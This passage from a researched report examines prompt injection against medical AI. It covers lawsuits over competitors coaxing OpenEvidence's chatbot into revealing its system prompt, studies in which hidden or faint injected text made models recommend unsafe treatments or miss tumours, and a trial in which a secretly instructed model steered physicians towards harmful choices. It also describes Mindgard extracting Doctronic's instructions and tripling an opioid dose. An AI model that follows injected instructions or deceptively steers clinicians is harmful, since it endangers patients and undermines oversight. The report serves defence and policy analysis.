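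Pathway Medical described a single 15-minute chat under the officer's own name, in which the chatbot repeatedly gave variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." He held a Canadian licence and had no US identifier. Pathway called the number he entered "non-valid", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it belonged to someone in Florida. It also alleged that OpenEvidence's own staff had used placeholder numbers to access Pathway's product.

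#### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

The complaint did not establish a central part of the trade-secret claim, that Pathway had obtained the system prompt. It quoted the officer's prompts but not the chatbot's replies, and it made the allegation only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a party suspects but cannot yet prove. Pathway answered that the Act covers acquiring, using or disclosing a secret, but not failing to get one. It also objected that the complaint never identified what in the prompt was secret.

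If the chatbot refused every request for its prompt, that would help show that OpenEvidence had taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, but would do little to prove theft. If the chatbot recited the prompt, OpenEvidence could prove the taking more easily, but Pathway could argue that the text was available to anyone who asked.

The allegedly borrowed identifier offered a way around the second problem, because lying to gain access may count as improper means even if asking questions does not. Fabio Marino, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law, said that a user with legitimate access who simply asked the right questions could argue that no misappropriation had occurred.

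Earlier cases on improper means support different conclusions. In 1970 a federal appeals court found that hiring a photographer to fly over a chemical company's construction site might be improper. In another case, described in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held in 2020 that this could be improper even though anyone could look up each quote, but added that collecting quotes by hand was unlikely ever to be improper.

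On that reasoning, fifteen minutes of typing looks proper, but a large automated campaign might not. The comparison is imperfect because the insurance site existed to give out quotes, while OpenEvidence says it trained its model to withhold the prompt. A court could reasonably see even a few successful questions as getting past a barrier.

Beck Reed Riden treats it as an open question whether breaking a tool's terms of use turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, argued in the Bloomberg Law article that a company should not be able to make easily discovered information a trade secret by banning reverse engineering and then releasing the tool to the public.

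#### Computer fraud, copyright and contract

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Pathway Medical relied on a 2022 decision involving LinkedIn to argue that the Act does not apply to public websites. That decision came from the federal appeals court for the western states, so it does not bind judges in Massachusetts. The facts also helped Pathway less than it suggested, because if the public could ask only two questions a week, as the complaint said, an ordinary visitor could not have sent dozens of prompts in one sitting. OpenEvidence put its losses above $5,000, mostly for investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway replied that the Act is concerned with technological harm, such as corrupted files.

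The copyright claim rested on a law against circumventing technical measures that control access to protected works. Pathway cited a Massachusetts ruling that logging in with a valid password, even without permission, is not circumvention. It also cited a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office concluded that the law did not inhibit certain research using adversarial prompts. The report was not a court judgment, and it dealt with researchers, not competitors. But Pathway read it to mean that a hostile prompt is technically indistinguishable from an ordinary one, and that reasoning would apply no matter who typed the prompt.

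OpenEvidence based its contract claim on terms that banned impersonation and attempts to bypass protective measures. Pathway called these terms "browsewrap", meaning terms that claim to bind anyone who uses a site, and argued that Massachusetts courts do not enforce them. This argument was stronger for casual visitors than for registered users, and the complaint alleged that the officer had accepted the terms when he signed up. Pathway also argued that the conversation had caused no loss because it yielded nothing.

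#### How the Doximity case ended

OpenEvidence sued Doximity, which runs a professional network for clinicians and has its own AI assistant. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reported that OpenEvidence's lead lawyer, Stephen Broome, argued that existing law already protected "underlying computer code", though the facts might be new. His argument assumes that a system prompt is code. OpenEvidence's complaint against Pathway repeatedly used the term "system prompt code", but also defined it as a set of instructions to the model, which can be written in ordinary English.

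In September 2025 Doximity asked the court to dismiss the case, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. The defendants argued that the prompt was not secret because anyone could ask the chatbot for it, and that the complaint described only attempts, according to Steptoe. OpenEvidence did not contest the point and filed an amended complaint that dropped the trade-secret and copyright claims. It may have been conceding that those claims were weak, or just trying to speed up the rest of the case.

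After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway in October and said it would pursue the same allegations against Doximity, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, described the Pathway suit as perhaps the most closely watched of Massachusetts's recent trade-secret cases.

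HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other* reported that Doximity in turn accused OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims. In November, two rivals told the judge that OpenEvidence had used the courts in a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360.

Judge Richard Stearns ruled in January 2026 that both sides' claims and counterclaims could proceed, according to the Taiwanese news report *Medical AI data-theft dispute ends as OpenEvidence and Doximity settle* (Ho Ying-chen, 2026), which cites the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. By then OpenEvidence was claiming computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. A ruling at this stage means only that a claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true, but it was a setback for the view that prompting a public chatbot can never create liability. Steptoe notes that the defendants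 admitted in a court filing that they had caused queries about a "system prompt" to be submitted. Doximity denied wrongdoing.

The two companies settled before trial in mid-October 2026 and asked the court to dismiss every claim and counterclaim permanently. They were still exchanging evidence, and Ho reports that OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important communications after a dispute about the history of its messaging app. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) also reported the settlement, which ended the last of the three suits.

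The Veracity case had settled a year earlier, on terms that were not immediately available when Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) appeared. The suit never included a trade-secret claim. Steptoe suggests this may be because anyone who asks can see a chatbot's answers. If OpenEvidence's allegations were true, a competitor could copy much of what made the product useful without seeing the system prompt, which weakens the case for treating the prompt as the company's most valuable asset.

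### The questions left open

Troutman (2025), a law firm, asked in a column on the Doximity suit whether details that a model freely gives out can still be a trade secret. The three suits ended without an answer to that question, and without a final decision on several others:

- whether a system prompt can be a trade secret at all, and how precisely its owner must describe it to the court;
- whether persuading a chatbot to reveal its prompt is improper or ordinary reverse engineering, and whether breaking the terms of use changes the answer;
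- whether someone who uses another person's credentials, or asks for hidden instructions, breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when part of the service is open to everyone;
- whether a hostile prompt circumvents a technical barrier under copyright law;
- what damages, if any, a company can recover for an attempt that fails.

The contract and computer fraud claims lasted longest of those aimed at prompting itself. Steptoe advises providers to ban prompt injection in their terms and to make users click to accept them. It also recommends limiting repeated queries and filtering the system prompt out of answers. Both may keep the prompt private and would help show a court that the provider had taken reasonable measures. Good-faith testers also face legal uncertainty, because they may type much the same words as a competitor and cannot yet point to a ruling that protects them.

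A contract can deter a rival company that has money and a reputation to lose, but not a stranger who posts a hostile letter to the cardiology clinic, because that person has never agreed to any terms. If the leaked prompt contained a working password, the hospital would still have to change it, find out which records the intruder had opened and tell the patients concerned, even if a lawsuit against the provider's competitor looked promising.

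## Healthcare: what manipulated models do to clinical decisions

Researchers studying attacks on medical AI have mostly measured the model's answers, because models are cheaper to test than doctors. There was little evidence about whether doctors notice a manipulated answer until October 2026, when a team published an experiment in which 225 physicians received advice from a model with secret instructions to mislead them.

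### Attacks on medical advice and images

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and a medical chatbot. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). They compared the resulting 108 attacked conversations with 108 control conversations. In the attacked conversations, software added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment. This text sometimes used details of the patient's case to make a poor treatment sound sensible, and sometimes cited invented research in favour of a dangerous one.

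The models then recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), against 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the attacked conversations. For the most harmful scenarios, such as giving a pregnant woman thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, the paper reports that the attack succeeded in 33 of 36 trials (91.7%). But its list of scenarios implies 45 trials at that level, so the figures for the two highest levels of harm may have been swapped. This would make little difference, since the other figure is 93.3%.

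All three were cheap models from 2024 or early 2025. In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time, using malicious code in the patient's browser to alter the first message. The attack worked in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while no control run produced the unsafe advice. Five runs of one scenario can't establish a rate, but the result contrasts with a large public contest in which attackers got GPT-5 to take a harmful action in only 1–3% of chats. This is probably because the contest put the malicious text in material that the model read, which developers train models to distrust, whereas here it arrived as the patient's own words. Anyone able to alter a patient's messages has already broken into the browser or something behind it, so the test is better evidence of what a manipulated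 model will recommend than of how easily a stranger could manipulate it.

Attackers can insert instructions more easily through images, because hospitals routinely receive scans from outside clinics. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. Each model described them with and without an added instruction to report the organ as healthy, which was placed in the image, in an earlier image or in the accompanying text. Across 594 attacks, every model missed far more tumours than it did without the instruction.

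| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Against GPT-4o and Reka Core, text too faint or too small for a person to easily notice was about as effective as large, clear text. Faint text had much less effect on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of tumours when the text was faint, fewer than with no attack, which suggests that the model couldn't read it. Even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious cancers, so no hospital would have relied on them. The study is mainly useful now for showing that an image can carry a prompt injection.

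### What has changed with newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun either experiment on the models of late 2026. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the oncology study, came nearest to repeating it in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They showed four models 100 clips of surgical video and asked them to spot things such as bleeding, polyps and needles. False statements in the prompt cut the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%, and the other three fell to between 21% and 26%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had spotted every bleed, but it missed about a quarter of them when the video carried a false caption. The paper appeared in July 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier.

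The benchmark *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, June 2026) tests newer models on 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, each asked with and without an added sentence that is false but plausible and supports a wrong answer. Across 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the added sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1% of its originally correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 65.0%, even though it had the best score without the false sentences. Falsehoods presented as official guidance were the most effective, succeeding 69.5% of the time.

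These rates are many times higher than those developers now publish for prompt injection, which for the leading models are often a few per cent. Part of the reason is that Zhou and colleagues' false sentences contain no instruction, so a model trained to ignore commands in documents has nothing to ignore. A human doctor who read that a guideline had changed might also change the answer. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions judged the original answer still clearly correct in only 84.3% of cases, so some of the models' changed answers may have been reasonable.

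*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that a bare statement of a wrong answer misled every model tested, including GPT-5.4, more than fabricated evidence for that answer did. If the models had been weighing evidence, the fabricated evidence should have misled them more, so reasonable updating doesn't fully explain why they were misled.

The other reason for the gap is that a medical attack can succeed without making the model do anything unusual. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested this on a working application that writes reports on hospital visits, including whether the patient has Covid-19. Kearns attacked the original version and then a redesign that gave each agent only the data and tools it needed, using five small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The success rate of attacks aimed outside the report,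 for example at other patients' records, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, and none disclosed a record. The redesign was much less effective against attacks that changed the diagnosis, which made up 32 of the 35 successes against the redesigned version.

This is a small study by one developer, but general injection tests also found that attacks close to the requested task succeed more often. For the cardiology clinic, this means tight permissions protect the records much better than they protect the urgency grade. As Kearns points out, an altered report also looks like any other, so nothing about it prompts a second look.

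More encouragingly, *MedMisBench* found that average accuracy returned almost to normal when the models also received a true sentence supporting the right answer, alongside false ones for all the wrong answers. The stronger commercial models gave up fewer than 10% of their correct answers under these conditions. A single false claim does the most damage when nothing contradicts it, which is a reason to check the letter against the hospital's own records.

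An attack's success rate also does not measure how much harm it could do to patients. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) attacked 13 downloadable models and had another model rate each answer's potential for harm from 0 to 4. Attacks hidden in retrieved documents produced a larger share of moderate harm than attacks in the user's message, and defences that lowered the overall success rate did not reliably lower the rate of severe harm. The absolute rates are hard to use because about 27% of the ratings were unreadable and the researchers counted those as unsafe. Still, a hospital comparing two products should ask which failures would have injured someone, since the product with fewer failures could have more harmful ones.

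### Whether the clinician will notice

Clusmann and colleagues responded to their findings by recommending that people double-check critical decisions. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that US states passed more than a dozen laws on AI in healthcare in 2026, most of which similarly require a person to sign off before an AI-assisted decision reaches a patient. The premise in both cases is that a competent clinician with the final say will catch a manipulated answer.

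*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test of how a manipulated model affects physicians' decisions. The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight disciplines, and all had expertise in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves. They could consult a model while making a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases. Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing that its instructions had changed. The model was instructed to steer the physician towards correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful ones in the adversarial condition. A panel of experts had agreed on both sets of options beforehand.

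Across 2,485 decisions, the share of harmful choices rose from 2% with the aligned model to 49% with the adversarial one, and the share of correct choices fell from 83% to 25%. With the adversarial model, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the aligned model. Of those 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians reported suspecting that it was systematically steering them. Experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

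A similar experiment on the general public found the same lack of suspicion. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday choices, including a weight-loss medicine. In the financial scenarios, advisers with a hidden aim shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points, yet between 79% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. A hospital therefore can't use satisfaction scores to tell whether someone has tampered with its assistant.

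Barrit and colleagues compared a malicious assistant with one instructed to favour the right answer, and did not report results for physicians working alone. The 47-point difference is therefore between physicians using a malicious assistant and physicians using an unusually good one. Unaided physicians would probably have scored below 83%, and might have chosen the harmful options more than 2% of the time. Physicians given the malicious assistant still rejected the harmful option in about half of the decisions, so they were much better than no safeguard, though many then chose another wrong option.

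The experiment also does not measure how often anyone attacks a clinical system, which nobody seems to know. It gave the attacker an unusually strong position, because the researchers wrote the model's instructions. The model could therefore keep up its deception through a series of decisions and answer each physician's doubts. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder who had changed the system prompt, could do the same. Someone who hides a line in a referral letter has much less control, because the model still has its developer's instructions to summarise the letter honestly. The persistence that Lee, Jun and colleagues found suggests that one injection can affect several later replies. But repeating a bad recommendation is easier than adapting it to a sceptical specialist, and there is no good evidence yet that an outsider's text can make a model keep adapting for long.

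Physicians do better against bad advice that isn't designed to mislead them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult treatment decisions, in which the AI's recommendations were often poor. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. The difference from Barrit and colleagues' result is probably partly due to intent, since an honest but weak recommendation doesn't come with arguments designed to defeat objections. It may also matter that these physicians saw a recommendation rather than having a conversation with the AI.

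Results from real clinics are less comforting. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined nearly 1,500 responses from an assistant in African primary care, of which evaluators considered 115 potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice in full in 22% of those cases and in part in another 37%. They did not act on it in the remaining 42%. Only 37 of the 115 responses raised major safety concerns, and nobody was attacking the system. Still, if clinicians under ordinary pressure let through more than half of an unmanipulated system's mistakes, it would be optimistic to expect them to stop most of the errors an attacker introduces.

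Clinicians trained to evaluate AI answers can still be misled by them. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Half of them then received suggestions with planted errors in three of their six cases. They averaged 73.3% on a score of diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received only accurate suggestions. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped. Explaining a model's predictions may also offer little protection. In an earlier US study that Bihorac also reports, 457 clinicians lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when they saw biased predictions, and showing them which parts of an X-ray the model had used recovered little of that loss.

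Even contrary evidence may not stop physicians from trusting a wrong AI output. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, whatever they thought of AI in general.

Changing the order in which clinicians see information seems more promising. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. At the cardiology clinic, the person approving a move down the queue could read the letter and choose a grade before seeing the assistant's proposal. This would use up time the hospital bought the assistant to save, so it makes sense only when a wrong decision would be dangerous.

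Reading the letter also matters because a summary can leave out important information. Lazarus reports on NOHARM, a benchmark of 1,100 real clinical cases that tested medical assistants from OpenEvidence and Doximity as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. With no attack, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions. A cardiologist may recognise a wrong dose in a summary, but even an expert cannot tell from the summary alone that it has left out an allergy. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would therefore have good reason to remove information rather than add it.

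Clinicians also have a legal reason not to voice the scepticism on which the safeguard depends. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported in November that researchers had found doctors who disagree with an AI system could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

The premise is therefore too strong. A clinician in charge will catch some manipulated answers, and NOHARM also found that doctors give better care with AI than without it, so removing either the clinician or the AI would be a mistake. But a signature on the assistant's output is weak evidence that anybody checked it. A hospital that relies on clinician review as one of its defences should test that review as it tests the model, by including altered summaries of invented patients in a rehearsal and recording how many the staff catch.

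### Safety reminders and separate checks

The easiest remedy is to add a reminder to the model's instructions. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a study led from Mount Sinai in New York, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to do something unsafe, such as ignoring an allergy alert or cancelling a follow-up appointment to reduce workload. The models chose among four actions, two harmful and two safe. The study compared plain requests with requests that included a short reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with policy or patient safety. Across more than 10 million answers, the reminder reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%.

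The average combines very different results for the two kinds of case. The reminder lowered the share of harmful choices from 10.6% to 7.2% in invented cases, and from 46.6% to 24.5% in cases built from real discharge notes. As expected, social pressure also had an effect, though a small one. Without the reminder, an order from a superior led to harmful choices 16.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the same request with no pressure.

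*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, journal version September 2026) reports that 19 of the 20 models improved with a reminder, but it does not claim to estimate the risk in deployed systems. When the researchers put the same question to a model ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4% of cases, so a hospital that runs each test once could easily miss a failure. The test format probably also made the reminder look more effective than it is, because one of the safe options was often to escalate, and a cue to "verify or escalate" came close to naming the right answer.

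Reminders have been less effective elsewhere. Researchers who put MedGuard's 1,000 questions to 16 models found only limited and inconsistent gains from safety instructions, according to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026). *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested a warning against injected text in patient records. The warning reduced the attack success rate from 28.7% to 20.1% on Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable model, but only from 52.2% to 51.0% on the older Llama 3.3. The Mount Sinai requests were openly unsafe, so a model with a reminder could recognise them. Many of Sakib and colleagues' injections read like a consultant's note, and a general warning gives the model no way to tell a false note from a true one.

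Sakib and colleagues also tested whether several agents would catch what one missed. In some experimental medical systems, models acting as different specialists discuss a case before deciding. An injection succeeded in 60.9% of cases against one such system running on Llama, a higher rate than against Llama alone. The agents all read the same poisoned record, so they tended to agree on the same wrong answer. Clusmann and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that a second copy of the model, told to look for malicious content, failed to protect three of the four models they tested.

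A narrower check worked much better. Sakib and colleagues noticed that models that had followed an injected note usually rejected it when asked separately whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported it. So their defence separates the findings in a record from the opinions about them, tests each opinion against the findings alone, and then decides again without the opinions that failed. This cut the attack success rate to 4–7% on multiple-choice questions, with almost no loss of accuracy in ordinary cases. The defence was weaker when the models had to write their own recommendations, which is closer to real clinical work. In those tests, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%.

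The cardiology clinic could use the same idea to compare each proposed grade with the symptoms and results in the letter, and show the cardiologist any mismatch. A specific mismatch is easier to act on than a general duty to be vigilant. The check would probably catch a forged sentence from a "specialist" calling a case routine when the letter describes fainting during exercise. It would help much less against a patient who invents the fainting, because the false symptom would be part of the evidence used for the check.

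## Healthcare: who has to test, and who answers for the result

### Doctronic's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a New York company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for Utah patients with long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Utah law normally leaves that decision to licensed clinicians, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited period so that a company can try out a product under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) did so for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in the title.

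A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label of the old prescription. The system compares the label with the patient's entry in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and the original agreement limited it to a list of 192 medicines.

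In January 2026 Mindgard, a London firm that sells AI security testing, got Doctronic's public chatbot to disclose its hidden instructions and to triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin. The error could have carried over into a note for a physician. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that Mindgard told Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January that the flaws remained, and two days later the ticket was closed again.

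Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, told MedCity News that the Utah version takes medicines from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases and refers anything unusual to a physician. Other code, which the chatbot cannot change, limits it to the approved list of medicines, which excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle compared Mindgard's result to persuading a chatbot to say that red is green. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

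The state largely agreed with the company. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, acknowledged an outside red-team report of "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". The office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and a clinician was still authorising every prescription.

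These replies are convincing about OxyContin, because a drug list enforced by ordinary software still works after someone has fooled the model. They are less convincing about the drugs the system is allowed to renew, which include blood thinners, and diabetes pills that can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Renewing a blood thinner at the usual dose could badly hurt a patient who has just had a bleed, and preventing that depends on the system asking the right questions and acting on the answers. Neither Mindgard's test nor the replies show whether anyone could manipulate that part of the pilot.

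### What the agreement required Doctronic to test and report

The agreement did not fill this gap. Its benchmarks measure how often the AI approves a renewal, how often physicians agree with it and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases also measure patient satisfaction and how many patients and pharmacists ask for a human. A judge model reviews every conversation. None of the benchmarks involves anyone trying to deceive the system. The agreement's cybersecurity clause covers conventional precautions, such as keeping test systems separate from live ones.

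Doctronic's best-known accuracy figure has the same limitation. In a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study tested the AI on honest patients seeking urgent care, not on renewals or attacks.

Doctronic has to send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals accepted and denied, the rate of agreement with physicians, user complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any complaint it receives and any adverse health outcome it becomes aware of. A security firm's warning isn't clearly a complaint or an adverse health outcome. The monthly report must also include "technology assessments". A cautious company might take that term to cover such a warning, but another could reasonably read it more narrowly.

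### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They were concerned that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The board's role is only advisory, and the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce answered in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

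The state's answer was reasonable in April, but it applied only to the first phase. The pilot is meant to test whether the AI can work without advance review, so the board's concern becomes more pressing as the pilot succeeds. Even in the first phase, review is a weaker safeguard than the letter implied. In the experiment with 225 physicians described earlier, most of those who made a harmful decision with a manipulated model had noticed nothing unusual about it. Doctronic also employs the physicians who review its renewals.

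Other critics asked who should produce the safety evidence. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argued that the job belonged to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, and not to a commerce department with a mandate to encourage innovation. In an article summarised in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Mello thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis" because many patients struggle to get renewals, but found no plans for an independent evaluation after launch. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, objected to the whole idea, telling Nolan (2026) in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that even routine care requires someone who can recognise when a case isn't routine.

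The case for going ahead with the pilot also rests on safety. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, points out that people die every year because they can't get their medicines. Stopping the pilot would prevent any harm from a manipulated renewal, but some patients would run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment. An adversarial test of the pilot system would have addressed much of the security concern without delaying anyone's prescription.

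The state has since tightened the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must now review the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, instead of the first 250 in total. The state also removed the heart-rhythm medicine flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, from the list. Both had been listed despite the reviews before launch, so the list that Doctronic relied on in its reply to Mindgard needed checking too.

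### Nolla Health and the later pilots

Utah has since approved several more pilots. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced one in which an AI diagnoses mild acne and issues the first prescription. Physician review loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Decision given to the AI | Renewing an existing prescription, from about 190 medicines | Diagnosing mild acne and prescribing a first treatment for the skin |
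| Review before the prescription is sent | A physician, for the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Two physicians independently, for the first 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | The next 1,000 patients, under the original terms | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Long-term review | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |
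| Condition for moving on | Meeting agreed benchmarks, and state approval | Safety targets including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and written state approval |

Nolla's AI decides more than Doctronic's, but its mistakes should usually do less harm. It can prescribe only creams and similar treatments, and fixed rules exclude children, pregnant patients and severe cases. A patient could still lie about being pregnant, but a physician reading the same questionnaire would be no more likely to catch the lie.

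The stages are a sensible way to find ordinary errors. They are much less likely to find a rare attack, because the AI can disagree with physicians in one case out of 20 and still meet its target. Suppose someone manipulates five prescriptions in a month during the last stage. A random 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵), and the reviewer would then have to notice the problem. A record of no serious harm among 500 patients is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%, and it provides little evidence about resistance to attacks if nobody attempted one during that period.

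The state has moved closer to requiring adversarial tests. It says that outside auditors and academic health organisations "stress-test system guardrails" in pilots of Nolla's type, and that approved third parties will carry out technical vetting of new proposals. Companies must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. These terms improve on Doctronic's original ones, but the office's description omits how often the stress tests happen and whether testers try to deceive the AI. The tests would be most useful if testers could attack the system with invented patients before each reduction in physician review.

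A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, and two co-authors questioned the Doctronic pilot's legality in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the pilot "might be a violation of the law" and that it all depended on the FDA. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

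### What the FDA asks device makers to test

The FDA has security rules for the products it treats as medical devices. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to "cyber devices", which broadly means devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must also show that its processes give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components. The FDA can turn away an application that lacks these.

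The agency describes the test evidence it expects in its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, revised in June 2025. A submission should include four kinds of test:

- tests that each security feature works as designed;
- tests that the defences stop the threats the manufacturer has identified;
- tests for vulnerabilities, including the effect of malformed or unexpected input;
- penetration tests, with a report on the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, the duration, the methods and the findings.

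The FDA also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example once a year. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to meet the law's requirements another way.

If the cardiology assistant were a device, the second kind of test could easily cover hostile letters. The manufacturer would list prompt injection as a threat, describe its defences and report what happened when testers attacked them. But the guidance applies to everything from insulin pumps to imaging software and doesn't single out prompt injection. A manufacturer that left it off the list could submit a thorough penetration test of its servers without testing any hostile letters, unless the FDA's reviewer asked for that. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, has separate cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems.

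### The software that falls outside

Much clinical software is not legally a device at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports a clinician's decision if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline;
- it gives its recommendations to a health professional;
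- it lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The cardiology assistant could plausibly qualify for the exemption. It reads letters, proposes a grade to a cardiologist and can display the original letter beside its summary. It would probably lose the exemption if it also interpreted the heart tracings that family doctors attach. The FDA may also be stricter about software that handles urgent decisions. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on the exemption and relaxed its approach to some tools, including those that give a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

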